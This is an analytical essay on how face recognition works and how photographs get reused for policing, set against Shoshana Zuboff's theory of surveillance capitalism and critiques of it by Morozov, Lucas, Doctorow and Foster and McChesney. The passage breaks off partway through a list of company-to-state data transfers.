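# Surveillance capitalism and the reuse of face data for social control

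## How a photograph of a face becomes data that can be reused

Face recognition uses computers to decide whether two images show the same person's face. People use it to unlock phones, airlines to board passengers, shops to watch for known thieves, and police forces to identify suspects. Many of these uses draw on ordinary photographs, including ones taken for other purposes, such as a driving licence or a wedding album.

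The American social scientist Shoshana Zuboff uses the term surveillance capitalism for an economic order that takes human experience as free raw material for predicting and shaping behaviour for profit. She counts faces among the things taken, and argues that images gathered for one purpose end up serving policing and repression. Repurposing, also called function creep, means using data for a purpose other than the one it was given or collected for. Social control means getting people to conform to rules or to a ruler's wishes, through sanctions, exclusion or fear of being identified. Either can happen without the other. A company that trains a photo-sorting feature on its customers' holiday pictures has repurposed them without controlling anybody, while a police force that photographs prisoners to recognise them later is using the images for their original purpose.

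### From image to match

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual steps. Software first finds the face in the picture (detection), then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and other features fall in standard positions (alignment). A neural network turns the aligned face into a list of numbers called a face template. Developers train the network so that pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The system then compares two templates by computing a single number, the similarity score, and declares a match if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

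The system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean 90% certainty. One developer's scale runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000. Lowering the threshold reduces misses, where the system fails to join two pictures of the same person, but increases false matches, where it joins pictures of two different people.

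An old photograph can become more useful for recognition while in storage, because anyone who keeps the photograph itself, and not only the template, can run it through a better model later. Grother illustrates this with two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave the pair similarity scores so high that fewer than one in 2 million pairs of strangers would reach them.

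### Verification, identification and analysis

Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a face belongs to the person it is claimed to be. Examples include unlocking a phone by face and holding a passport up to a camera at a border gate.

Identification is a one-to-many search that compares a face with many stored ones to find whose it is. The stored set, called the gallery, consists of templates and whatever information the operator has attached to each, which need not be a name. One of NIST's illustrations has an entry for "Bob on LinkedIn" beside one for an unknown person seen in London on a certain day. An operator can therefore use a gallery to link two sightings of someone nobody has yet named.

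Operators run identification in two ways. For boarding an aircraft, they set a high threshold and let the system act by itself. In a police investigation, they often set no threshold and have the software return a ranked list of candidates for a person to review. The list has a top candidate even when the right person is not in the gallery. Live face recognition runs identification on people as they pass a camera, using a list of wanted faces or another gallery. Border agencies are also interested in searching moving crowds. *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit* (Kimery, 2026) describes a US trial on pedestrians leaving the country.

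Face analysis infers traits or states from a face without identifying the person. *About Face*, a survey of how researchers test these systems (Raji and Fried, 2021), includes age, gender and facial expression in this category. NIST tests face analysis separately from face recognition. In age estimation, the ranking of algorithms changes with the ages tested, the demographic group and the image resolution (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the*).

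### Why a face is unlike a password or a cookie

People cannot change their faces the way they can change a leaked password or delete cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a returning browser. Their faces are also visible to everyone in the street.

A face is also easier to collect than other parts of the body. Grother compares faces with fingerprints and irises as targets for theft. A thief can find faces on social media, conference pages and corporate websites, or simply take a photograph in public. To copy a fingerprint, a thief needs a mark left on a surface or a sharp close-up, and capturing a brown iris requires near-infrared light. Raji and Fried write that by 1996 US officials had embraced the face as something that could identify and track people without their active participation.

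Ageing makes a face harder to match, but only slowly. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with other photographs of himself. In the 2026 version of the test, a photograph from 2021 returned the portrait as the top match with a high score, as did one from 2014 that showed him in full profile. The test covers only one person and is not a benchmark, but it shows that a stored photograph can still identify someone 17 years later.

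### Why bigger galleries need stricter thresholds

If a face recognition system makes one false match per million comparisons between strangers, searching a gallery of 1 million faces for someone who is not in it will produce one false match on average. With the same software and match threshold, searching a gallery of 10 billion will produce an average of 10,000. To get back to an average of one, the operator would have to raise the threshold until strangers matched only once in 10 billion comparisons. The system would then miss more genuine matches, especially those that rely on poor pictures.

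The general formula, which Grother gives, is for the chance that a search returns at least one false match:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)^N

Here f is the false match rate for a single comparison and N is the size of the gallery. When N × f is far below 1, the chance of at least one false match is close to N × f, so a gallery ten times as large makes a false match about ten times as likely. In the example with 1 million faces, N × f equals 1, but the chance is about 63%, because some searches return more than one false match and others return none. The formula assumes that a search consists of N separate comparisons. Some algorithms work differently, and their false match rate per search stays roughly constant as the gallery grows.

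### How many alerts are right

Suppose 50,000 people walk past a street camera that compares each face with a list of 100 wanted people. The system detects 90% of the wanted people who pass and makes one false match per million comparisons. It will then raise a false alert for 1 in 10,000 passers-by, or about 5 innocent people. At these rates, how far an officer should trust an alert depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd.

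| Wanted people present | Correct alerts expected | False alerts expected | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 64% (9 of 14) |
| 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 15% (about 1 in 7) |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | none |

The same arithmetic helps interpret a well-known figure from the early street trials. Raji and Fried cite a 2019 finding that 81% of the suspects flagged by the London police's system were the wrong people. Those errors were serious for the people officers stopped, but we can learn little about the software from this figure without knowing the size of the crowd and the number of wanted people in it. Even with a false alert rate of 1 in 10,000, the system in the table flags a slightly higher percentage of wrong people when one wanted person walks by.

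### What the current tests find

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) is the main public source on accuracy. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on images the developers have never seen. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reported that in April 2025 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had the lowest miss rate on police mugshots, 0.07% with 12 million people in the gallery. At that rate, about 7 in every 10,000 searches for someone who is in the gallery fail. The leaderboard compares algorithms at a setting where 3 in 1,000 searches for someone who is not in the gallery return a false match, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1N*. If the formula above holds, that setting allows roughly one false match in 4 billion comparisons.

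NEC stands out less than it did. The gaps between vendors were narrowing in August 2026 (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). A month later, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the identification rankings (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*). Many buyers can now get high accuracy on good photographs.

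Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, describes the differences between demographic groups as persistent in the September 2026 verification results. For one algorithm from 2023, Grother gives a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65, at the same threshold. For identification, NIST's December 2025 slides include one case where false positives were about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, and another where they were 19 times higher for West African women. The slides also include an algorithm that keeps the difference within a factor of 3.

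The make-up of the test gallery explains a little of this. More faces mean more chances of a false match, and the gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women (94,115) as East European women (27,994). But 3.4 is far less than 200, and West African women, the smallest group in the gallery, still had the higher rate.

Misses and false matches have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* traces misses largely to bad photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a tall person. False matches occur even between high-quality portraits, possibly because the training images included too few people from the group being matched. Consistent with this explanation, some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. Better cameras will not fix this problem, but choosing an algorithm carefully might, because NIST (2019) found that the most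 equitable identification algorithms also ranked among the most accurate.

The makeup of the gallery and the operator's choice of whom to search for can widen the gap further. Grother gives a hypothetical example of a gallery with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, where strangers in the smaller group match each other 100 times as often as strangers in the larger one. After 1,000 searches for people from each group, the smaller group has 200 false positives and the larger group has 8.

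### From the test to the street

For its demographic tests of identification, NIST searches with portraits like those people supply for a visa, taken with an attendant present and a dedicated camera, in an even pose and without glasses. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of pose, light, sharpness and resolution within which recognition should work. Outside that range, misses increase, and false matches can increase too. Two different people can get a high similarity score when one of the pictures is only 32 by 24 pixels, and a distant face on a street camera may cover few pixels.

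The accuracy lost with a given street camera is hard to predict. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports tests in which images with poor quality scores fairly often still matched correctly. NIST has a separate evaluation for video of people who are not cooperating, and mugshot results cannot replace it.

Tests of face recognition software don't measure what people do with its output. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed a misidentification. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and was held for 11 hours over a carjacking. Video showed a suspect who was not pregnant, so police could have caught the mistake without a better match threshold.

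### Three routes to a second use

A photograph can enter this machinery as training data, as an entry in a gallery or as input for inferring traits.

During training, each picture helps set the network's internal numbers. Developers want many pictures of many people, which they can find on the web. Raji and Fried surveyed 133 face datasets containing 145 million images of 17.7 million people, and found that many dataset creators had taken pictures from online platforms without consent. The finished model also works on people outside the training set, so those in it are hardly easier to find than anyone else. But their pictures have improved a tool that its owner may use against other people.

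To add a face to a gallery, an operator computes a template from a photograph and stores it with a name or a web link. A new image of that person can then lead back to that name or link. This requires only an existing model and a stock of labelled photographs, with no new training. A social media picture can also be the starting point for a search, as when police take one from a protester's page and compare it with a gallery of licence photographs.

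In trait inference, software uses a photograph of a face to estimate the person's age, mood or, far more contentiously, political leaning, and may never identify them by name. Someone then acts on the estimate, perhaps by showing the person an advertisement or refusing them a sale.

Each route needs its own evidence. A research paper that lists photographs scraped from the web shows that they were used as training data, but not whether any police force can search for the people in them. Answering that requires knowing what is in the force's gallery.

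## Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism and the place of faces in it

Zuboff developed her theory from the history of online advertising, and faces come into it fairly late. She published an early version in a 2015 article, "Big Other", and the full account in a 2019 book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Zuboff (2020) presented the argument in an essay for the *New York Times*. *Caveat Usor*, a book chapter from about the same time, treats it as a question of who gets to know what. *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (Zuboff, 2022) recasts the theory as a history in four stages. The core of the theory stays the same throughout, though she becomes more certain of some claims.

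### What Google found in its search logs

When the dotcom boom ended in 2000, Google had a very good search engine and no reliable way to make money from it. It also had logs of what people searched for and clicked on. Engineers used the logs to improve search results for users. According to Zuboff, while investors were threatening to leave, the engineers discovered that they could also use the logs to predict how likely a user was to click on a particular advertisement.

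That forecast is worth money wherever advertisers pay by the click. Suppose a shoe shop offers $1 a click and a bakery offers 50 cents. If 1% of users would click on the shoe ad and 4% on the bakery's, showing the shoe ad a thousand times would earn $10, while showing the bakery's as often would earn $20. A company that cannot estimate the two rates will probably show the shoe ad, because the shoe shop pays more per click.

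Zuboff calls the data behind such forecasts behavioural surplus, meaning data about people's behaviour that exceeds what the company needs to run or improve the service they are using. Whether a record counts as surplus depends on its use. The same click can help rank search results and place an ad, but it is surplus only when used to place the ad.

Google's revenue rose by 3,590% between 2001 and 2004, from about $86 million to about $3.2 billion. (In her 2020 essay, Zuboff dates the rise from 2000, but the percentage fits the 2001 figure.) The public learned of it only in 2004, when Google sold shares and had to publish its accounts. Zuboff calls the increase the surveillance dividend and argues that it drew investors, and then other companies, into the same business. The increase is a rough measure of what the surplus data was worth, because it covers all of Google's revenue and the company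 also had far more searches and advertisers in 2004 than in 2001.

She also argues that the business depended on secrecy. Douglas Edwards, a former Google executive, recalled in a memoir that the co-founder Larry Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot and endanger our ability to gather data". In a 2003 patent application, Google's inventors described how to infer a user's profile even when the user had left out details for privacy reasons. The application does not show that Google ever used the method.

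### From predicting behaviour to changing it

Zuboff defines a prediction product as a computed forecast of what someone will do, sold to those who profit from knowing it. She calls the trade in these products a human futures market. The comparison with wheat or oil futures is loose, because an online advertiser usually doesn't see the forecast and instead buys ad space on the screen of someone predicted to respond.

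Many of these sales happen by automatic auction while a web page loads. The auctioneer sends details about the user to the bidders, and nobody can control where the data goes afterwards. Zuboff cites an estimate by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that these auctions expose the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times.

Facebook took up the model after hiring Google's head of online advertising, Sheryl Sandberg, in 2008. By 2016 its engineers were describing a system that took in trillions of data points a day and made more than 6 million predictions a second. Other industries followed, or wanted to. In 2018 Ford's chief executive talked about plans to make money from data on the 100 million people in its vehicles, combined with data its lending arm already held on their jobs, incomes and marriages.

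Competition then pushes companies to improve their forecasts. More data makes forecasts better, so companies collect it in bulk (economies of scale). Different kinds of data also help, so companies expand from clicks to location, voice, health and faces (economies of scope). Forecasts are most reliable when companies help make them come true, so companies start to intervene in what people do (economies of action).

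The step to intervention matters most for any claim about control, and Zuboff supports it with cases from Google and Facebook. Niantic, a company that began inside Google, released Pokémon Go in 2016, a phone game in which players look for imaginary creatures in real places. Restaurants and shops paid for visits by players. A leaked Facebook document described "loyalty prediction", a service that identifies customers likely to switch brands so that an advertiser can reach them first. Another, written for advertisers in Australia and New Zealand, claimed that Facebook could tell when any of 6.4 million young people felt stressed or useless. Facebook denied targeting people this way, and a former product manager accused it of lying.

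Pokémon Go shows that businesses will pay for visits. The Facebook documents describe services that the company was offering to advertisers, so it had reason to exaggerate what they could do. Facebook's researchers also published experiments on voting (2012) and mood (2014), which are better evidence because the researchers changed what users saw and measured what followed. But in the essay Zuboff reports only that the experiments worked, not how large the effects were.

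### Instrumentarian power

Instrumentarian power is Zuboff's term for the power to know and steer behaviour through digital systems, without terror or ideology. She calls the network of connected devices behind it Big Other, to distinguish it from George Orwell's Big Brother. Totalitarian rulers used violence and wanted people to believe, but an instrumentarian company is indifferent to what people believe. It uses cues, default settings, rewards and comparisons with friends to get people to act in ways that it can record and profit from.

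Zuboff holds that instrumentarian power depends on people failing to notice it, since those who notice can resist. But face recognition has a chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful acts because they think they may be watched or identified, only if they know about the cameras or suspect them. A police force that films demonstrators to frighten them is using an older kind of power, though with better equipment. Evidence that cameras deter protest would therefore not confirm her account of instrumentarian power. We would also learn little about protest from evidence that hidden targeting increases sales.

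The power rests on what Zuboff calls epistemic inequality, the gap between what people can know and what can be known about them. Her first example in the chapter is Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer. Searches for his name still brought up a notice of his home's foreclosure from years earlier. In 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice recognised a right to have such links removed. Google's Eric Schmidt described the case as a collision between a right to be forgotten and a right to know. Zuboff replies that both sides were claiming a right to know about one man's past, and that the court decided who held it. On this view, people have privacy when they hold the right to decide who knows about them.

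### The four stages

In the 2022 paper, Zuboff divides the history of surveillance capitalism into stages. In each, companies find a new way to make money, take over a decision that belonged to individuals or public institutions, and harm society in a new way.

| Stage | Economic operation | Governing function taken over | Social harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Behaviour becomes a commodity | Collecting data about people secretly and in bulk | Deciding who may know about a person's life | Loss of privacy; the spread of false information |
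| 2. Knowledge becomes concentrated | Acquiring the computers, experts and AI that make sense of the data | Deciding what gets studied and who sees the results | Epistemic inequality |
| 3. Companies steer behaviour remotely | Using profiles to change what people do | Governing how individuals and groups behave | Public debate arranged artificially, for profit |
| 4. Companies dominate the system | Using control of phones and networks as leverage | Setting terms for elected governments | Weaker ties between people, society and its institutions |

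For stage one, the most useful document on repurposing comes from privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising group. In 2021 they warned colleagues that the company could not confidently promise regulators "we will not use X data for Y purpose", because it had too little control over where data went. Its advertising models used 15,000 features. One, which recorded whether a user had moved away from their home city, drew on about 6,000 data tables. The engineers compared the problem to getting ink back out of a lake. They were also asking for investment, which may have encouraged them to exaggerate the problem, but the document is still unusually direct evidence that a large company could not restrict data to its original use.

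In stage two, the companies with the most data also hired many of the people able to analyse it. According to figures Zuboff cites, 57% of American computer science PhD graduates in 2016 took jobs in industry and 11% became tenure-track academics. She argues that the needs of search engines and social networks now shape which questions researchers ask. The false information in stage one has a similar commercial cause, because a network that earns by the amount of activity earns the same from a post that spreads hatred as from one that spreads joy. Zuboff calls this attitude radical indifference.

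Her main case for stage three is Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Channel 4 News in London examined leaked campaign files on almost 200 million American voters. The campaign had marked some of them for "deterrence", hoping they would stay at home. In Wisconsin, Black voters were 5.4% of the population but 17% of those marked for deterrence. National Black turnout then fell 7 percentage points from its 2012 level. Zuboff concludes that surveillance capitalism "tipped the scales for Trump". In the earlier book chapter, she had left open the political effect of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that took Facebook data and used it for political targeting.

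The turnout figures don't support the firmer conclusion. In a newspaper analysis that she cites, Black turnout fell by 5.3 points in swing states, where the campaign was said to have concentrated its targeting, and by 4.3 points elsewhere. If the advertising caused the whole difference, it lowered Black turnout by one point. In Wisconsin that comes to roughly 0.05% of voters, and Trump won the state by nearly 0.8% of the vote. Some of the decline may also have been because Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot. In one Milwaukee precinct, only 206 of the 636 people marked for deterrence voted, but the campaign chose them using detailed profiles and may have picked people who were already unlikely to vote.

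The stage four case comes from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. European teams were designing phone apps to tell people they had been near someone infected, and some governments wanted the apps to send data to their health authorities. In April 2020 Apple and Google announced a design that kept the data on people's phones. Ministers from Germany, France, Italy and Spain tried and failed to persuade Apple to accommodate them, and nearly all EU governments then gave in.

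Zuboff describes private companies overruling elected governments in an emergency, and the episode shows that they could. It also fits badly with the idea that data collected by companies ends up with the state. Two of the largest companies refused to build a system that would have sent the data to governments, and some 300 scientists publicly opposed designs that could expose people's contacts.

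Zuboff argues that each stage makes the next one possible, so regulating the later harms is futile and the law should abolish secret mass collection instead. In her cases, later practices do draw on data gathered earlier, but she picks those cases from the companies that went furthest, so they cannot show that collection usually leads to the later stages.

### Why governments left the companies alone

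Zuboff attributes the lack of regulation partly to free-market ideology. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a policy paper on electronic commerce. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead, and it left privacy largely to companies. By 2000 a majority of the US Federal Trade Commission had concluded that self-regulation was not enough and proposed basic federal privacy protections.

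Peter Swire, who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, later wrote that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the focus moved to security and Congress lost interest in regulating how companies used information. Zuboff calls what followed surveillance exceptionalism, an unwritten policy of leaving the companies alone because their data was useful to the security services. She takes the legal logic from Jack Balkin of Yale. The US Constitution restricts what the government may collect about people but gives little or no protection to information on a company's servers. An agency could therefore rely on a company to gather information that the agency could not lawfully gather itself.

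Some officials were open about wanting the data. In March 2013 Gus Hunt, the CIA's chief technology officer, told a conference that the agency tried to collect everything and keep it forever. He spoke appreciatively of Facebook, where he said people had posted 35% of the world's digital photographs. Later that year documents from Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency collected data from nine companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple. Zuboff also cites a study of 13 countries, most of them democracies, which found that all 13 governments collected data in bulk.

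This is good evidence that governments wanted company data and got it. Zuboff's causal claim, that they held back from regulating to protect the supply, is harder to establish. Swire describes a change of attention, which could happen without anyone deciding to protect a source of data. Lobbying and free-market belief could also have produced the inaction, and Zuboff herself gives both as causes. Hunt's remark shows that the CIA had noticed the photographs, but not that it ran face recognition on them.

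Zuboff also warns of a "fusion" of state and company power and gives more recent examples. Amazon has admitted giving police data from its Ring doorbell cameras without a warrant or the owner's consent. Law enforcement agencies buy location data that phone apps collect. Others have used data from advertising auctions to profile Black activists. Ring is the most relevant example for face data because its cameras record whoever comes to the door, but giving police a video does not mean that anyone has run a search on the faces in it.

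### Where faces come in

Faces first appear in the theory as one more source of behavioural surplus. Zuboff lists a face's identity and the emotions its "microexpressions" convey alongside exclamation marks and the stoop of someone's shoulders. Face analysis fits this part of the theory better than identification does, because a company forecasting what someone will buy could use their mood without knowing their name.

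Her example in the 2022 paper is Rekognition, an Amazon service that analyses images for business customers. In 2019 Amazon announced that the service had become more accurate at detecting emotions and could now also detect fear. Zuboff comments that people do not grant Amazon knowledge of their fear and that the company secretly takes it anyway. Her claim goes further than the announcement, which shows that Amazon was selling software that would label a face as fearful, but not whether the label is right, whose pictures the customers send in, or whether Amazon keeps the results for its own forecasts. If a shop used the service on its visitors without asking, the shop, rather than Amazon, would be taking that knowledge from them.

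Zuboff also discusses faces in her account of rights. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, two American lawyers, argued for a legal right to privacy. Zuboff writes that Brandeis was moved partly by the newspaper photographer's camera, which gave a person's face a life independent of its owner. She takes this as an example of a right that nobody needed to write down until something threatened it. Her modern version, in the 2020 essay, would bar companies from claiming a right to someone's face, using it as free raw material for analysis, or owning and selling anything computed from it. Taken literally, this would cover every commercial face recognition model, since developers compute the model from the faces in its training set.

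### The argument that privacy is not private

The 2020 essay also connects ordinary photographs with repression. Zuboff starts from the common view of privacy as a personal bargain, in which someone trades a little information for a useful service. When Delta Air Lines tested face recognition at Atlanta airport, it reported that 98% of nearly 25,000 weekly customers accepted. Boarding took two seconds less per passenger, or nine minutes less for a wide-body aircraft. Such a bargain is hard to object to if it affects only the passenger.

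Zuboff argues that the data people give up, or have taken from them, affects other people too. Surveillance systems need this data to work well, so face data given up in one place can make a control system more effective somewhere else. She concludes that "privacy is not private" but a collective good.

The argument works best for training data, where pictures of some people help to build a tool for recognising others. But removing one image from a training set of 10 million would make no noticeable difference, so a person who refuses consent protects nobody else. This is a good reason to want a law as well as better consent forms.

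Linking faces to a particular harm, though, requires tracing them to the system that caused it. Zuboff doesn't do this in the Delta example, where she offers no evidence that anyone used the Atlanta scans to train a system. She supports the connection with a Microsoft dataset instead. Citing the *Financial Times*, she writes that it held 10 million images taken from the internet without anyone's knowledge, supposedly for academic research only. Its users included companies such as IBM, state agencies including the US and Chinese militaries, and two Chinese suppliers of equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where China keeps members of the mostly Muslim Uyghur minority under constant surveillance. Microsoft took the dataset offline in 2019.

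This claim has several parts to test. Even if the Chinese suppliers used the pictures, they may have used them only to compare their software with a rival's, and sold a product trained on something else. The essay does not quite rule this out. In a note to the 2022 paper, however, Zuboff writes that a face in a graduation photo ends up training the systems that watch Uyghur families in camps. That is true only if a model trained on such photos is running in Xinjiang.

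### What her evidence can support

Zuboff works from patents, earnings calls, speeches, leaked documents, memoirs, journalism and interviews. This is a sensible way to study secretive companies, because they describe themselves differently to different audiences. In April 2019 Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's developers that "the future is private". Within two months, as Zuboff points out, the company's lawyers argued in a California court that sharing information on Facebook removes any reasonable expectation of privacy.

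But executives want to impress their listeners in speeches and earnings calls, so their boasts about what a system can do are weak evidence that it does it. The 2022 paper draws on interviews with six anonymous people (two data scientists who had worked on the Apple and Google system and four senior European officials). Zuboff was struck by how closely they agreed, but at least one of the officials had been on the losing side of the argument with Apple, and none of the six was among the academics who had campaigned for keeping the data on phones.

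Secrecy also makes the theory hard to refute. When Facebook denied targeting young people's emotions, Zuboff said the denial invited more scrutiny, and she treats such reassurances as part of how these companies mislead the public. She may well be right about Facebook. But if a leak counts as evidence and a denial as a sign of concealment, it is hard to say what would count against her. Breaking the theory into smaller claims helps, because readers can then test each one against other people's evidence.

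### Four claims to test

The argument linking photographs to social control consists of four claims, which do not all depend on one another. A government with a good face recognition tool can arrest demonstrators whether or not predictions about shoppers have ever changed what they bought. Targeted advertising could also be highly effective even if no government obtained face data.

1. Companies take faces without consent. Dataset records, court findings and regulators' decisions can settle this case by case. Some cases will fall in between. In 2019 Google's contractors offered homeless people in an Atlanta park $5 gift cards for a face scan, so those people knew about the scan, but that does not tell us whether they understood what it was for.

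2. The faces flow to states. This could mean that a government receives the photographs, searches a company's gallery, or buys a model that a company trained on them, and each would need separate evidence.

3. Predictions change behaviour. An advertiser's satisfaction proves little here, because people may do what a forecast said they would have done anyway. The test is a comparison with similar people whom nobody targeted, and the size of the difference matters as much as its existence.

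4. The result is social control. It is not enough that a government owns the cameras, or that an advertisement sold a jacket. People must be conforming more than they would have without the technology.

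## Objections to the theory and rival explanations

Most of Zuboff's prominent critics share her alarm about the large technology companies but disagree with her about where the companies' power comes from. This disagreement has practical implications for face data, because each explanation implies a different source for the photographs and a different customer for them.

### Ordinary profit-seeking

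The technology critic Evgeny Morozov (2019), in *Capitalism’s New Clothes*, grants that Zuboff documents the companies' conduct exhaustively. He objects that she explains the surveillance and leaves the capitalism unexplained. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To show that a new economic order exists, Zuboff has to find conduct that the ordinary pursuit of profit cannot explain.
2. Any profit-seeking company would collect data and steer its customers if doing so were cheap, legal and lucrative.
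3. Her evidence therefore fits old-fashioned capitalism with better computers just as well.

Morozov separates a modest claim about surveillance capitalism from an ambitious one, according to *Capitalism's new clothes*, a Spanish summary of his essay (cristobalrn, 2021). The modest claim is that companies such as Google and Facebook gather data at the expense of their users' autonomy. The ambitious claim is that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism, and that the need to extract data and modify behaviour now overrides older business motives. Morozov thinks Zuboff asserts the ambitious claim without proving it. He says she supports it with the circular argument that surveillance capitalists behave as they do because surveillance capitalism requires it.

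Uber is one of Morozov's counterexamples to Zuboff's theory. It collected plenty of data while losing billions of dollars a year, and Morozov thinks investors funded it so that it could beat its competitors. Amazon uses data from its Kindle readers both to recommend books and to advertise, so this data falls on both sides of Zuboff's distinction between improving a service and exploiting a surplus. In Morozov's own, simpler theory, companies seek long-run profits by outgrowing rivals, pushing costs onto others and using political influence, and they collect data where it helps.

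The best reply is that this theory fits both a company that collects everything and one that advertises its restraint, so it is little help in predicting which to expect. Zuboff's account of Google is more specific because it identifies a discovery (that search logs can be used to predict clicks), a date and a buyer. Her 2022 paper also allows the giants to have different business models and claims only that they share an underlying economic logic. This lets her theory cover Amazon but also makes it harder to test.

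Morozov's objection succeeds against the claim that a new order has replaced the old one, but it barely weakens the narrower claims about faces, which could all be true of ordinary capitalists. He also criticizes Zuboff for concentrating on how companies treat consumers and neglecting their business with other companies and with governments, which he considers generally more profitable. This criticism is more useful here because police forces and border agencies are among the main buyers of face recognition.

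### What the surplus is surplus to

In *The Surveillance Business*, an essay in the *New Left Review*, Lucas attacks the idea of behavioural surplus on the grounds that data is not used up. Google can use a click to rank search results and then use the same click to help place an advertisement, so the second use does not draw on a leftover quantity of data. Lucas also asks why, if commercial use is what makes data surplus, Zuboff finds surplus in China's social credit system, which rewards and punishes citizens for purposes of government.

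Lucas also rejects the language of theft, because someone who spies on a neighbour and writes down what she does has not taken her behaviour from her. That seems right, but Zuboff can drop the word "theft" and keep her complaint. A woman whose photograph ends up in a police gallery still has her face, but she has lost some control over who can recognise her, whether or not anyone owns the data.

Another objection is that prediction has economic limits. Companies buy most advertisements, so advertising is a cost to the rest of the economy, and the firms that sell it depend on their customers' profits. These firms also could not sell perfect forecasts to competing advertisers. If a household has $100 to spend this month and two shops each buy a guarantee that it will spend all of it with them, one guarantee must fail. Lucas concludes that an advertising company needs forecasts just good enough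 to keep several advertisers bidding for the same customers. He suggests that "attention economics", in which companies compete for people's limited attention, may describe the business better.

Zuboff answered the attention argument in 2022. She writes that people who believe it may think they can protect themselves by looking away, even though companies gather most of the valuable data without anyone's awareness. This is true of cameras, which record people who never notice them. But Lucas is describing what companies sell, not how they collect data, so both can be right. His point about the $100 still counts against her claim that companies are driven towards total certainty.

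### Monopoly and the sales pitch

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, thinks Zuboff believes too much of what the companies tell advertisers. In his summary of the argument, which Boing Boing (2020) republished, the danger comes from monopoly power, and AI-enhanced brainwashing has little to do with it. The reasoning has three premises:

1. Much of the evidence that companies can steer people comes from companies with advertising to sell.
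2. A company that merely finds likely buyers can produce the same impressive sales figures as one that changes minds.
3. Market dominance can explain the harm without any special power of persuasion, because users have nowhere else to go and monopoly profits pay for lobbying.

Finding buyers can look like persuading them, as a hypothetical example shows. An advertiser shows a washing machine to 1,000 people whose searches suggest that theirs has broken, and 50 of them buy it. Of 1,000 people chosen at random, 5 buy it. The targeted campaign looks ten times as effective. But if 48 of the 50 would have bought the machine anyway, the advertisement caused only two sales.

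Facebook's voting and mood experiments partly answer Doctorow's scepticism, because they compared people who were shown different content. They show that a platform can have some influence, which is much less than the control Zuboff describes. Randomised trials of targeted persuasion can measure how much influence it has. Until such trials are done, doubting the companies' marketing claims, as Doctorow does, is a better starting point than accepting them.

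Doctorow's remedy is more open to doubt. *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* blames unchecked monopolism and the abuses it allows, so the natural response is to restore competition. According to cristobalrn's summary of Morozov, Zuboff objects that a break-up would give us ten surveillance capitalists instead of two. In 2022 she added that economic regulation and antitrust law address only part of the problem, since concentrated economic power also brings political and social power. Her own remedy is to abolish secret mass collection, which a break-up alone would not do.

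Doctorow reasonably replies that companies with strong competitors have more reason to fear losing users and less money to spend on fighting privacy laws, so a break-up could make a ban on collection easier to pass. This argument works best where people can see what a company does and leave, but someone whose face is in a face-recognition gallery is often not a customer and so can't leave.

A company does not need to dominate a market to gather faces. Clearview AI, a start-up, copied faces from the web and sold police the ability to search them. Monopoly may still have helped by bringing photographs together on a few enormous websites, since copying them from thousands of small ones would have been more work.

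### The state as customer and pioneer

In 2014 Foster and McChesney used the term "surveillance capitalism" in a rather different sense from Zuboff's. Their article, *Surveillance Capitalism*, appeared in *Monthly Review*, an American socialist magazine. Morozov drily calls their earlier usage "a minor genealogical inconvenience for Zuboff".

One rival explanation starts at the end of the Second World War, when American planners worried that the economy could produce more than it could sell. Military spending and a vast expansion of marketing took up some of the excess, and finance became another outlet after growth slowed in the 1970s. Each needed information about people. Armed forces and intelligence agencies watched foreign and domestic opponents, marketers studied customers, and lenders assessed borrowers. On this account, surveillance had already grown out of all three by the time Google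 arrived.

Foster and McChesney's history contains good evidence that state surveillance came before online advertising. In 1970 and 1971 Americans learned that the US Army had files on more than 7 million citizens. Its 1,500 plainclothes agents watched civil rights and anti-war protesters, among others. According to intelligence sources they cite, the Army sent its files to the National Security Agency over ARPANET, the military-funded network that preceded the internet, in about January 1972, almost 30 years before Google's discovery about clicks.

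They also show several ways in which data passed from companies to the state:

- Acxiom, a data broker with about 1,500 pieces of information on each of more than 200 million Americans, worked closely with the FBI, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security after September 2001.
- The telephone company AT&T sold call records to the CIA for more than $10 million a year.
- Other companies handed over data partly because the law compelled them to.

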